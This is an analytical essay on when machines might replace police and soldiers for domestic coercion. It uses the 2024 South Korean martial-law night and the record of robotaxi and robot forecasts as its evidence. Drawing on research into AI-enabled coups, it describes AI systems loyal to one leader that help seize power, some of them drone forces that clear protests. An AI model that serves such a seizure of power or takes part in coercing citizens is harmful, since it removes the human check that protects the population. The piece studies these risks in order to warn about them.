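# What failed forecasts about self-driving cars and robots imply for automated coercion

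## Forecasting when machines could replace human enforcers

Automated coercion is the use of machines in place of police or soldiers to watch, block, detain, disperse, injure or kill people in order to make a population obey. States already automate parts of this work, chiefly surveillance. There is little direct evidence about when machines could do the rest, allowing a government to put down resistance without people to carry out its orders. Related technologies provide more evidence. For over a decade, companies, officials and experts predicted dates for driverless taxis, automated warehouses, household robots and unmanned ground forces. Most of those dates were missed, though some machines, including small drones, arrived on time or early.

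The date matters because rulers have always needed human enforcers, such as police, soldiers and guards, to use force at home. Enforcers can refuse an order, carry it out slowly, or tell a journalist about it. Legislators have little time to write rules that would preserve this check if machines are five years from removing it, but if machines are fifty years away, there will be many partial cases to learn from first.

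### The soldiers at the National Assembly

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand that a president lift martial law. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, uses that night as his example of human restraint. Staff and legislators barricaded doorways and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle. When he pulled it free and pointed it at her, she asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?", and he backed down.

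The criminal court that tried Yoon for insurrection believed senior officers who testified that he told them to break down the doors, "even by firing guns if necessary" (The Dong-A Ilbo, *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim*, 2026). In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), which removed Yoon from office, the Constitutional Court found that he had ordered the special warfare commander and others to drag out everyone inside. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote against martial law to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

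*2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026) reports the account of Park You-soo, who grabbed two soldiers and hung on until all three fell over. He could tell that the troops were highly trained and were holding back, because they shoved forward to clear a path when they could easily have overpowered the staff with their weapons. After all 190 lawmakers present had voted to end martial law, the troops politely explained that they had no confirmation of the vote and had to wait for orders. This is one man's memory after two years, but it fits the court's phrase "passive performance" well.

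The soldiers did not mutiny, though. They arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in, and the national police chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, so some legislators had to climb a wall. A Seoul court later sentenced the former head of one special forces unit to 12 years in prison; prosecutors had accused him of leading the troops who broke the windows and cut the building's power (The Korea Times, *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role*, 2026). Five more commanders received between nine and 18 years for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Officers passed orders a long way down the chain of command, and compliance weakened mostly near the bottom, among men who would have had to injure strangers up close. The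 episode is good evidence that human reluctance can matter, but it doesn't show whether any machine could have done what the soldiers would not, which was to get through a barricaded building full of struggling people and carry the right ones out.

### The claim that machines could end this dependence

Tokson, a law professor, argues that automated policing favours autocrats. A largely automated force needs far fewer people, so a commander has fewer officers to win over. At the extreme, one person could dominate an area without human allies. Machines also lack the shame that stopped the soldier in Seoul, and they cannot blow the whistle.

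Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, reach a similar conclusion by studying how people seize power. They write that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could replace all of these people, and that answered to one leader, would remove this constraint. Robots could replace soldiers, and AI workers could replace people who went on strike.

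Machines might not have to replace every human enforcer. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that a military coup works by creating a shared expectation among soldiers that it will work. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. A tenth of an army can therefore take over a country even if the other soldiers prefer the old government, provided they do not know how many of them feel that way. Davidson applied the same reasoning to machines, arguing that if 10% of the AI systems are loyal to the plotter and the other 90% default to inaction in a crisis, the plotter wins. However, a force big enough to take a capital may be much too small to govern afterwards. Davidson gave the example of officers in Ghana who seized power but later handed it back, because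 discontent was widespread and the country needed the cooperation of people outside the army to function.

A machine capable of carrying out an unlawful order would not necessarily obey it. Tokson writes as though it would. Davidson and his co-authors are more careful. They expect pressure on designers to make military AI follow the law, and they tentatively suggest a hard rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens. They worry that a head of state could get loyal systems deployed despite such objections during a crisis or an arms race. The claim that machines could replace human enforcers therefore has a political part, about who sets the machines' rules, and a technical part, about what the machines can do. The record of self-driving cars and robots bears almost entirely on the technical part.

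Neither work gives a year when machines could replace riot police. Tokson says that semi-autonomous police robots "are in an early stage of development" and expects their use to grow as they get cheaper and better. Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses top human experts and can also control robots able to replace soldiers fully. They report that many researchers and industry leaders think AI will plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. But the sources they list for this are about AI in general. They also acknowledge that robots able to match people at every task still require significant technological progress, so the five-to-ten-year estimate is not a forecast for robot riot police.

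### Promises, targets and probabilities

The same list of sources mixes very different kinds of statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive within a few thousand days, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI in five to ten years. The list also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) ranged from 2047 to 2116 depending only on how the survey defined it, a spread of 69 years.

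Altman and Hassabis run companies that raise money and recruit staff partly on the strength of their predictions. They may believe those predictions, but a public date from a chief executive is at least partly promotion, and a missed one is weak evidence about what well-informed people privately expected. An official target, such as a ministry's plan to field a certain number of unmanned vehicles by a certain year, is a decision about what to aim for. Officials can miss it because the engineering failed, someone cut the budget, or the need went away.

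Only a probability estimate shows how confident the forecaster is, so it has to be judged differently. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance by 2025 has not blundered if it fails to happen. The usual Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In this case the forecaster scores 0.2² = 0.04, while one who had said 90% would score 0.81. Telling skill from luck takes a long run of scored forecasts, not one event. Much of the record of missed predictions about autonomous machines consists of promotional dates and targets, so the length of the delays should not be treated as the error of the best available forecasts.

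### What a forecast has to specify

The forecast "Robots will replace riot police by 2035" is too vague to score. A usable version might be "By the end of 2035, a national government will have cleared at least 1,000 resisting people from a street in its capital, with no police officer or soldier within a kilometre and at most one remote operator for every twenty machines." This version specifies the event, place, scale, permitted human help and date. Changing any of the first four can move the date by years.

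Place includes operating conditions as well as geography. Engineers use the term "operating domain" for the places, speeds, weather and times in which they have designed a system to work. A machine that can hold a dry, lit, level square may be useless in a stairwell or in snow. Scale also matters, because a government that clears one street once has not shown that it could clear forty towns in the same week.

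Human help is the easiest item to leave vague. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a distant person steers or moves the machine directly. In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests an action while the machine keeps control of its own movement. The difference mostly affects cost and safety for a taxi company, but for a ruler it determines how many people could still refuse. A force of 1,000 remotely driven machines, with one operator each, still needs 1,000 obedient people on shift at any moment, though they work in an office and nobody can seize their weapons. If one remote assistant can serve 50 machines, the force needs only 20 people at a time, and a ruler can probably find that many loyalists.

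### The tasks that make up coercion

"Coercion" is too broad to forecast as a single event. It consists of tasks that require quite different abilities, and existing machines are close to performing some of them but far from performing others.

| Task | What the machine has to do | Closest existing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Detect, identify and track people, without contact | Camera networks with face recognition, surveillance drones |
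| Guarding a fixed point | Notice people approaching a gate or line, then block or threaten them | Automated vehicles and sensors on mine and port sites |
| Pursuing | Keep up with a person through traffic, doors and stairs | Driverless cars, small drones |
| Arresting | Seize, hold and move a struggling person without killing them | Warehouse and household robots that handle objects |
| Dispersing a crowd | Move many people who can surround, blind or overturn the machine | Police robots, military ground robots |
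| Killing | Find a target and hit it | Armed drones, armed ground robots |

Yoon's side attempted or ordered nearly all of these in a single night. The defence minister told the counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Police sealed the compound, though imperfectly. Commanders formed arrest teams, and Yoon wanted legislators dragged from the building, even if that required gunfire. Cameras and phone records could plausibly have located people, but dragging legislators out would have been harder to automate.

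Tokson describes a similar division of labour between Chinese police and their robots. Some robots patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people, and follow any they recognise until officers arrive to make the arrest. He also mentions robots that knock suspects over or fire nets at them, which comes closer to an arrest, but a human still has to take the netted suspect into custody.

If a state had automated only the two ends of the list, watching and killing, and a crowd refused to move, it could either let the crowd stay or start a massacre. In the scenario Davidson describes in the AXRP interview, the president orders drones to clear a protest, and they probably do not shoot everyone but do make people go home. That requires either machines that can physically disperse a crowd or people who leave because they believe the machines will shoot. Even unloaded guns can make a threat work.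 The court in Yoon's criminal case considered soldiers who entered an election commission complex that night with unloaded guns. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, it held that ten armed men arriving late in the evening would frighten an ordinary person, who could not know that the guns were empty. An armed drone overhead might have the same effect, at least until a crowd stayed and the drone did not fire.

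### Reasoning from past cases

Forecasters who lack direct evidence often use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can help forecast it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this method to correct overconfident expert predictions. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later contrasted this "outside view" with the "inside view" of planners who reason only from the details of their own project. Bent Flyvbjerg developed the method into a practical procedure for estimating the cost of large transport projects.

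Suppose engineers estimate from their plan that a city's new tram line will open in five years, but twenty earlier lines took nine years on average. The forecaster rates how well such plans have predicted opening dates in the past with a number *r*, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). The corrected estimate is the average for the earlier lines plus *r* times the difference between the engineers' estimate and that average. If *r* is 0.5, this gives 9 + 0.5 × (5 − 9) = 7 years. If past plans did not help predict opening dates, *r* is 0 and the estimate is nine years.

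Now suppose that the new line will run along a disused railway, and that the few earlier lines of that sort took only six years. With the same *r*, the estimate drops to five and a half. The city cannot tell from the arithmetic which class to use. The narrow class is more like the project but contains few cases, while the broad one contains many cases that may not be much like it. Unfinished projects are also a problem because their forecast lag, the time between the date forecast for an event and the date it happened, has no final value yet. A forecaster who drops them will make the class look more punctual than it was.

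Forecasts for automated coercion depend almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Driverless taxis suggest long delays, while small drones suggest that machines can arrive sooner than most people expect. Taxi companies also answer to passengers and regulators for every crash, whereas a repressive government may tolerate far more error. And if advanced AI speeds up robotics research itself, as Davidson and his co-authors think it may, forecasts based on any past class could be too slow. The task list narrows the choice somewhat, because driverless taxis are a reasonable guide to how long it takes to build a machine that moves safely among people in ordinary streets, but a poor guide for a machine built to kill people.

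## Driverless taxis: what was forecast and what arrived

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no driver or safety attendant on board. Forecasters have been predicting when robotaxis would arrive since the early 2010s, and many of the dates they gave were around 2020. By late 2026 Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, was running robotaxis in about 15 American metropolitan areas. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were running smaller services. How late robotaxis were depends on the forecast chosen and on what counts as a robotaxi service.

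### The dates companies gave

The industry grades automated driving from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car drives itself and never needs a human to take over, but only within its operating domain. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, in any conditions. Executives often forecast a year without saying which level they meant. The forecasts in this table come from a timeline that Quartz, a business news site, compiled in 2019, and the outcomes run to December 2026.

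| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Morgan Stanley, an investment bank | "Complete autonomous capability" as early as 2018, and in the whole market by 2026 | Missed on both dates |
| 2015 | Tesla | Full autonomy within three years | Missed |
| 2015–16 | Mark Fields, Ford | A Ford by 2021 with "no gas pedal, no steering wheel", driving itself in a predefined area | Missed |
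| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Missed; by 2019 Lyft had moved the target to 2029 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives from New York to Los Angeles "hands-free" by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | "2020 for the autonomous car in urban conditions, probably 2025 for the driverless car" | Waymo had robotaxis in five US cities in 2025; Renault-Nissan had none there |
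| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Full self-driving in 2020, with over a million robotaxis on the road | Missed; Tesla's taxi service began in 2025 with about 30 cars |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT and has founded several robot companies, keeps a longer list. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) includes 20 predictions by senior executives, gathered in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true, even late.

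Brooks grades forecasts strictly, and the executives were mostly forecasting their own products. Fields's forecast failed completely for Ford, which never fielded the car he described, but it was a few years too early for the industry, since other companies later came close to fielding one. Waymo's cars drive themselves in a predefined area, and Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

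Some people in the business were much more cautious. Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, reassured his drivers in 2014 that the change would take decades, and named 2035. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to level 5. In 2019 Jim Hackett, Ford's next chief executive, admitted that Ford had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". By then, few firms would still name a date.

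Musk was an exception, and his forecasts did not become more careful after a decade of missed dates. In October 2025, according to Brooks, he announced that Tesla's Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said instead that the fleet would double, to about 60. He had also wanted Tesla to open in six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, but it opened in none of them on time.

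### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with no cars to sell, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, between 50% and 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% in 2018. In July 2023 he thought that only Phoenix might qualify, and he lost.

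Christiano's 60% forecast got a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. He later thought 30–40% would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, and a forecast in that range would have scored between 0.09 and 0.16. A sceptic who said 10% would have scored 0.01. But Christiano argued that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and the rules were mature enough for companies to deploy, and the exact date when they reached a tenth city depended on chance events such as the pandemic.

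In July 2023 he also gave a new forecast. His median date for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities was January 2026, about two and a half years away. He was willing to bet at even odds on July 2028. He had changed the median within a minute of posting it, and he told readers to treat that as a sign of how unstable it was.

Waymo reached its tenth city almost on the median forecast date. It was operating in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta at the end of 2025, and it added Miami in January. On 24 February 2026 it started carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, for a total of ten metropolitan areas (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but San José is, and Waymo's Bay Area service already reached it, so the count is still ten.

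Waymo at first accepted only invited riders in the four new cities. In 2023 Christiano did not count San Francisco as open to the public while Waymo was restricting access there, so to be consistent, a city should count only once anyone can ride there. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) announced open access in Miami and Orlando in April. Waymo dropped the invitation requirement in Nashville on 25 June, according to a post in its *From the road* series (2026). It did the same in Dallas on 4 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 invited riders there. On 20 August Houston became the tenth city open to the public.

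So the event happened either one month or seven months after Christiano's median. The Brier score isn't informative for a median, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, but an error of at most seven months over two and a half years is small. He would also have won the even-odds bet on July 2028 with almost two years to spare. This result makes his first forecast look better too. In April 2016 he allowed a little over seven years for ten cities, and it took about ten years. That error is far smaller than Musk's.

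Christiano also forecast a harder version, in which the service had to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. His median was three and a half years, or January 2027. Waymo was far short of that coverage in September 2026, when it served about 50 of Houston's more than 600 square miles.

He also disputed the common story that experts had been wildly optimistic. He wrote that almost everyone he talked to in 2016 had thought 50% was too high, and that the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He attributed the field's reputation for optimism to Musk, to headlines that gave no probabilities, and to high company valuations, which can make sense even when success is unlikely if it would be profitable enough.

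Three people are a tiny sample, and Christiano was likely to meet sceptics because he was looking for someone to bet against him. Pratt's warning fits Christiano's account only loosely, because it concerned level 5, which running taxis in ten cities did not require. Still, Christiano's account is compatible with the table, since executives could have announced 2021 while engineers privately thought 2023 unlikely. If that happened, the missed dates are weak evidence that experts cannot forecast robots.

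### Brooks's predictions and how to score them

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens earlier, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. For example, he said that no American city would have a public freeway lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. No city has one now, so he was right, but this is little evidence that he can judge when things will happen.

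His predictions about taxis took more risk.

| Event | No earlier than | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Such services in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Ten metropolitan areas in 2026, with cars that only Waymo uses |
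| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 metropolitan areas |
| Taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area | 2032 | Disputed |

The 2020 date for Phoenix comes from EVMagz, a trade site. If it is right, Brooks's first prediction was wrong by a few months, unless the early service doesn't count because it ran in the suburbs. His ten-city prediction was good. He named 2025 as the earliest possible year when many executives expected far more, far sooner, and the tenth city opened in 2026.

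Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis for 2032 is disputed. By the end of 2024, anyone in San Francisco could summon a driverless Waymo from an app and ride across the city. In his January 2025 review, Brooks conceded that this "looks and feels like" the service he had described, eight years early. But he refused to mark the prediction wrong because there were "humans in the loop". Waymo's cars still call on remote assistance when they meet something they cannot handle. Brooks says that in 2018 everybody understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no such help, so in his view companies have delivered something else under the same name.

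He has evidence that the remote help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and stopped cars blocked junctions. He also says remote workers are believed to step in every few miles, but he cites no source and the companies do not publish the figure.

His other objection is closer to the wording of his 2018 prediction. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and the app chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his own door. The prediction specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations, and he had noted beside it that Uber and ordinary taxis already offered this. On a strict reading, a service that chooses where to stop has not met that standard.

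Even so, the plain reading is stronger. The prediction required the taxi to be driverless and did not mention remote operators. A passenger who walks a short way to a car with nobody in it has used a driverless taxi in any ordinary sense. Brooks also loosened his own rule in mid-2026, when he decided in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that services with remote operators could count towards his 50-city prediction, because the world had "changed out from under me". That concession was fair because it made the 50-city prediction easier to falsify. But if he applied it to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark that one wrong, and he still lists it as open.

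Brooks, a well-known sceptic, was therefore about eight years too pessimistic about when people could ride in cars without drivers, which is unusual because most such forecasts err towards optimism. His forecast holds up if the question is when the cars could operate without human help. That question matters more to a ruler who wants to be free of human enforcers, since remote workers could still refuse.

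### The services at the end of 2026

Published counts of Waymo's cities vary. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, wrote on 1 September that Waymo had reached 13 metropolitan areas, but included a Bloomberg table with 14 rows and said the total was really 15 if San José counted separately from San Francisco. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave 14 a day later. By 3 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) gave 15. It also mentions Las Vegas, which is missing from Herger's table.

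All these counts make the service look more evenly spread than it is. Of at least 3,800 cars in Herger's table, more than 1,200 were in the Bay Area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each. On 14 October Waymo opened its service to everyone in three of those four cities, which raised the number of open cities but added few cars.

Ridership has grown quickly. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, and the company claimed more than 500,000 by late October. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*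 (2026) reports that they add about 50 million each quarter.

In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for over a million rides a week by the end of the year. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. California had roughly 55% of the fleet. If cars in other states were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 a week, but the newer fleets are probably less busy. Waymo therefore seems likely to miss its target for rides by a third or more, even though it beat its target for cities, opening in about ten new ones in 2026 after promising five.

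Freeway service shrank over the same months, which a count of cities would not show. Waymo had carried paying passengers on freeways in five markets, including Phoenix and Miami. In November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides everywhere, as the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

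Tesla is harder to assess. Its Austin service started in mid-2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that all its taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind. On 9 November Tesla began offering rides in San Antonio, which Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) describes as driverless. The station also reports that Tesla had registered more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles in Texas by November, up from 42 in May. A registered car may not be in service, and Tesla did not answer the station's questions. Even so, Brooks's January judgement that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" already looks doubtful.

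Zoox is smaller. At the start of 2026 its rides were free and only for people who had applied, and Brooks wrote some months later that the public still could not really use it. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company with a regular service in the centre of a major American city. It suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Chinese companies, including Baidu and Pony.ai, also run robotaxis, but Christiano and Brooks both specified American cities, so they do not change either man's score.

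### How the definition changes the lag

In 2016, Ford and Lyft were promising something close to "self-driving taxis will arrive by the end of 2021". How late that forecast was depends on what "arrive" means.

| Meaning of "arrive" | Date reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in one metropolitan area | 2020, Phoenix | At least a year early |
| Driverless rides in a dense major city, for selected riders | 2022, San Francisco | Up to a year |
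| Service in ten metropolitan areas, partly by invitation | February 2026 | 4 years 2 months |
| Service open to anyone in ten metropolitan areas | August 2026 | Over 4½ years |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not reached | Nearly 5 years so far |
| Most ride-hailing trips | Not reached | Nearly 5 years so far |
| Taxis that need no remote helpers | Not reached | Nearly 5 years so far |

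The same forecast was therefore fulfilled early, slightly late, very late or not yet, depending on the row. People who call self-driving cars a failed prediction are usually thinking of the lower rows, and people who say the cars are already here are thinking of the upper ones. Different rows would also matter to different rulers. A ruler who feared only an uprising in the capital could make do with machines that worked in a single well-mapped city, whereas one who had to hold down a whole country would need something more like the 50-city version.

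The gaps between the rows also bear on how much warning a legislature would get. Waymo took about five years to expand from one metropolitan area to five, then less than a year to reach about 15. In January 2026 Brooks expected the number to double that year, and it roughly tripled. He still thinks 50 cities before 2028 is impossible, because he assumed that Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027. Starting from 15, it would have to grow a little more than threefold, about as much as it did in 2026. His forecast has much less room for error than it had in January, but he will probably be right, since many of the new fleets are tiny and regulators have begun to push back.

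## Why rare driving situations took so long to master

Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, he said that self-driving was still nowhere near done. Waymo did not open to everyone in a tenth American city until 12 years after that ride.

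The main technical reason is the long tail, the large number of situations that are each rare but together happen often enough to determine whether a system is reliable. Examples include a flooded underpass and a truck being towed backwards.

### Why a good demonstration proves little

Suppose a car meets one situation per mile that takes some judgement, such as a cyclist or a double-parked van, and handles 99% of them correctly. It will finish a ten-mile demonstration without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and on those trips passengers can't tell it from a perfect car. But it makes a mistake every 100 miles on average. At the roughly 550,000 miles a day that Waymo's fleet now drives, that would be about 5,500 mistakes a day.

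Engineers can fix the most common mistakes first, and this goes quickly at the start. Imagine that the car's 10,000 mistakes per million miles come from these sources:

| Number of kinds of situation | Mistakes from each kind, per million miles | Total mistakes, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

Fixing the ten most common kinds of situation in which the car makes mistakes removes 90% of the mistakes. Fixing the next hundred removes only another 9%. The car then makes a mistake every 10,000 miles. If many of those mistakes cause crashes, it is still worse than American drivers, who have a reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. A thousand kinds of situation remain, and fixing any one of them makes almost no visible difference.

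The engineers also have little data on the situations that remain. Each kind in the bottom row causes a mistake once in ten million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, says Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Over that distance, they would probably never have encountered any given one of these problems. Waymo's present fleet would encounter each of them about every 18 days. A large fleet therefore gathers this data much faster, but a company cannot safely run one without drivers until the cars can handle most rare situations. Developers got around this by paying trained operators to sit behind the wheel and take over when a failure looked imminent. The developers then worked out what the car would have done if nobody had intervened.

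### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work that follows a good demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% has two. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work, even though each removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

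That would be about two years per nine, which is enough for a rough check. Going from a mistake every 100 miles to a crash every 500,000 miles takes 3.7 nines, or between six and nine years at Tesla's pace. Cars improving at that pace from the time of Karpathy's ride would have been ready between 2020 and 2023, which fits the dates of Waymo's first driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. The agreement is partly luck, because the starting point is invented and Tesla's pace may not have been Waymo's. But the calculation shows how a flawless ride could come most of a decade before a usable service, even if engineers never got stuck on any one problem.

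Karpathy offered no measurements showing that the work per nine is constant. In the table above, the second nine takes ten times as many fixes as the first. The work could stay constant only if each fix dealt with about ten times as many kinds of situation as a fix for the previous nine. The work per nine therefore depends heavily on how well a car can apply what it has learned to new situations.

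### From written rules to learned driving

Driving software of the 2010s was mostly a chain of separate parts. One part turned sensor readings into a list of objects, another predicted where each object would go, and a third chose a path using rules and penalties that engineers had written. Neural networks were increasingly used to recognise objects, but engineers often handled an unusual situation by adding a rule or adjusting a penalty. A rule about traffic cones did not help a car handle a fallen branch, and new rules could conflict with old ones.

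By 2025 and 2026 the leading systems relied much more on large neural networks trained on recorded driving. These networks learn what other road users tend to do and how a good driver responds, so they can sometimes handle a situation that no engineer foresaw. But engineers find it harder to work out why a network made a mistake, and retraining it to fix one mistake can change how it behaves in other situations.

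Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade of delay had gone into robust perception and a little common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic away. Today's general AI models already have some of this, so he thought that moving AI into a new field might now be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced. He did not know how much of this the models could really do without extra work, and he thought they still had many gaps.

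Cars also have less power available for large networks than data centres do. A reader who replied to Christiano's 2023 post about his lost bets estimated the effect on a Tesla's range. The car's driving chip used 36 watts, so ten hours of driving took 0.36 kilowatt-hours from a battery that held about 55. Ten times as much computing would reduce the car's range by about 6%, and a hundred times as much would reduce it severely. The reader stressed that this was a rough estimate.

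Engineers can also study rare events in simulation, where a computer can stage one thousands of times without waiting for it to happen on a road. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the streets with realistic traffic and lets dangerous situations arise. Its developers tested the planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs. It crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every object, so errors in perception did not cause these crashes. Autoware is not Waymo's software, so the result is weak evidence about Waymo's cars, but it does show that choosing what to do in traffic is hard even for a system with perfect perception. Simulation is also limited because it can only produce behaviour that its model of traffic allows.

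### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

Even a car that has mastered the tail is hard to certify, because the worst failures are so rare. Suppose a car has a chance *r* of failing in any mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs so many failure-free miles that a car with rate *r* would have got through them with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

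*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is very close to 3, so the car has to drive about three times the average distance between failures without having one. Using the rates for American drivers that Kalra and Paddock collected, the formula gives these distances:

| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
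| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death on the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. If the rate were similar to that of human drivers, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

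Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so it must have passed the required 275 million early in July. This does not complete the proof. The formula assumes that nobody died, and Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The formula also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. Strictly, each important update restarts the count, and at its current pace Waymo needs about 16 months to drive another 275 million miles.

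### Waymo's safety record

The evidence is much better for injuries, which are common enough to count. Waymo reports about 180 crashes that injured someone over those 271.3 million miles, regardless of fault. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, so the reduction is 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it reports a reduction of 95%, with about three crashes compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

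The human figures come from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

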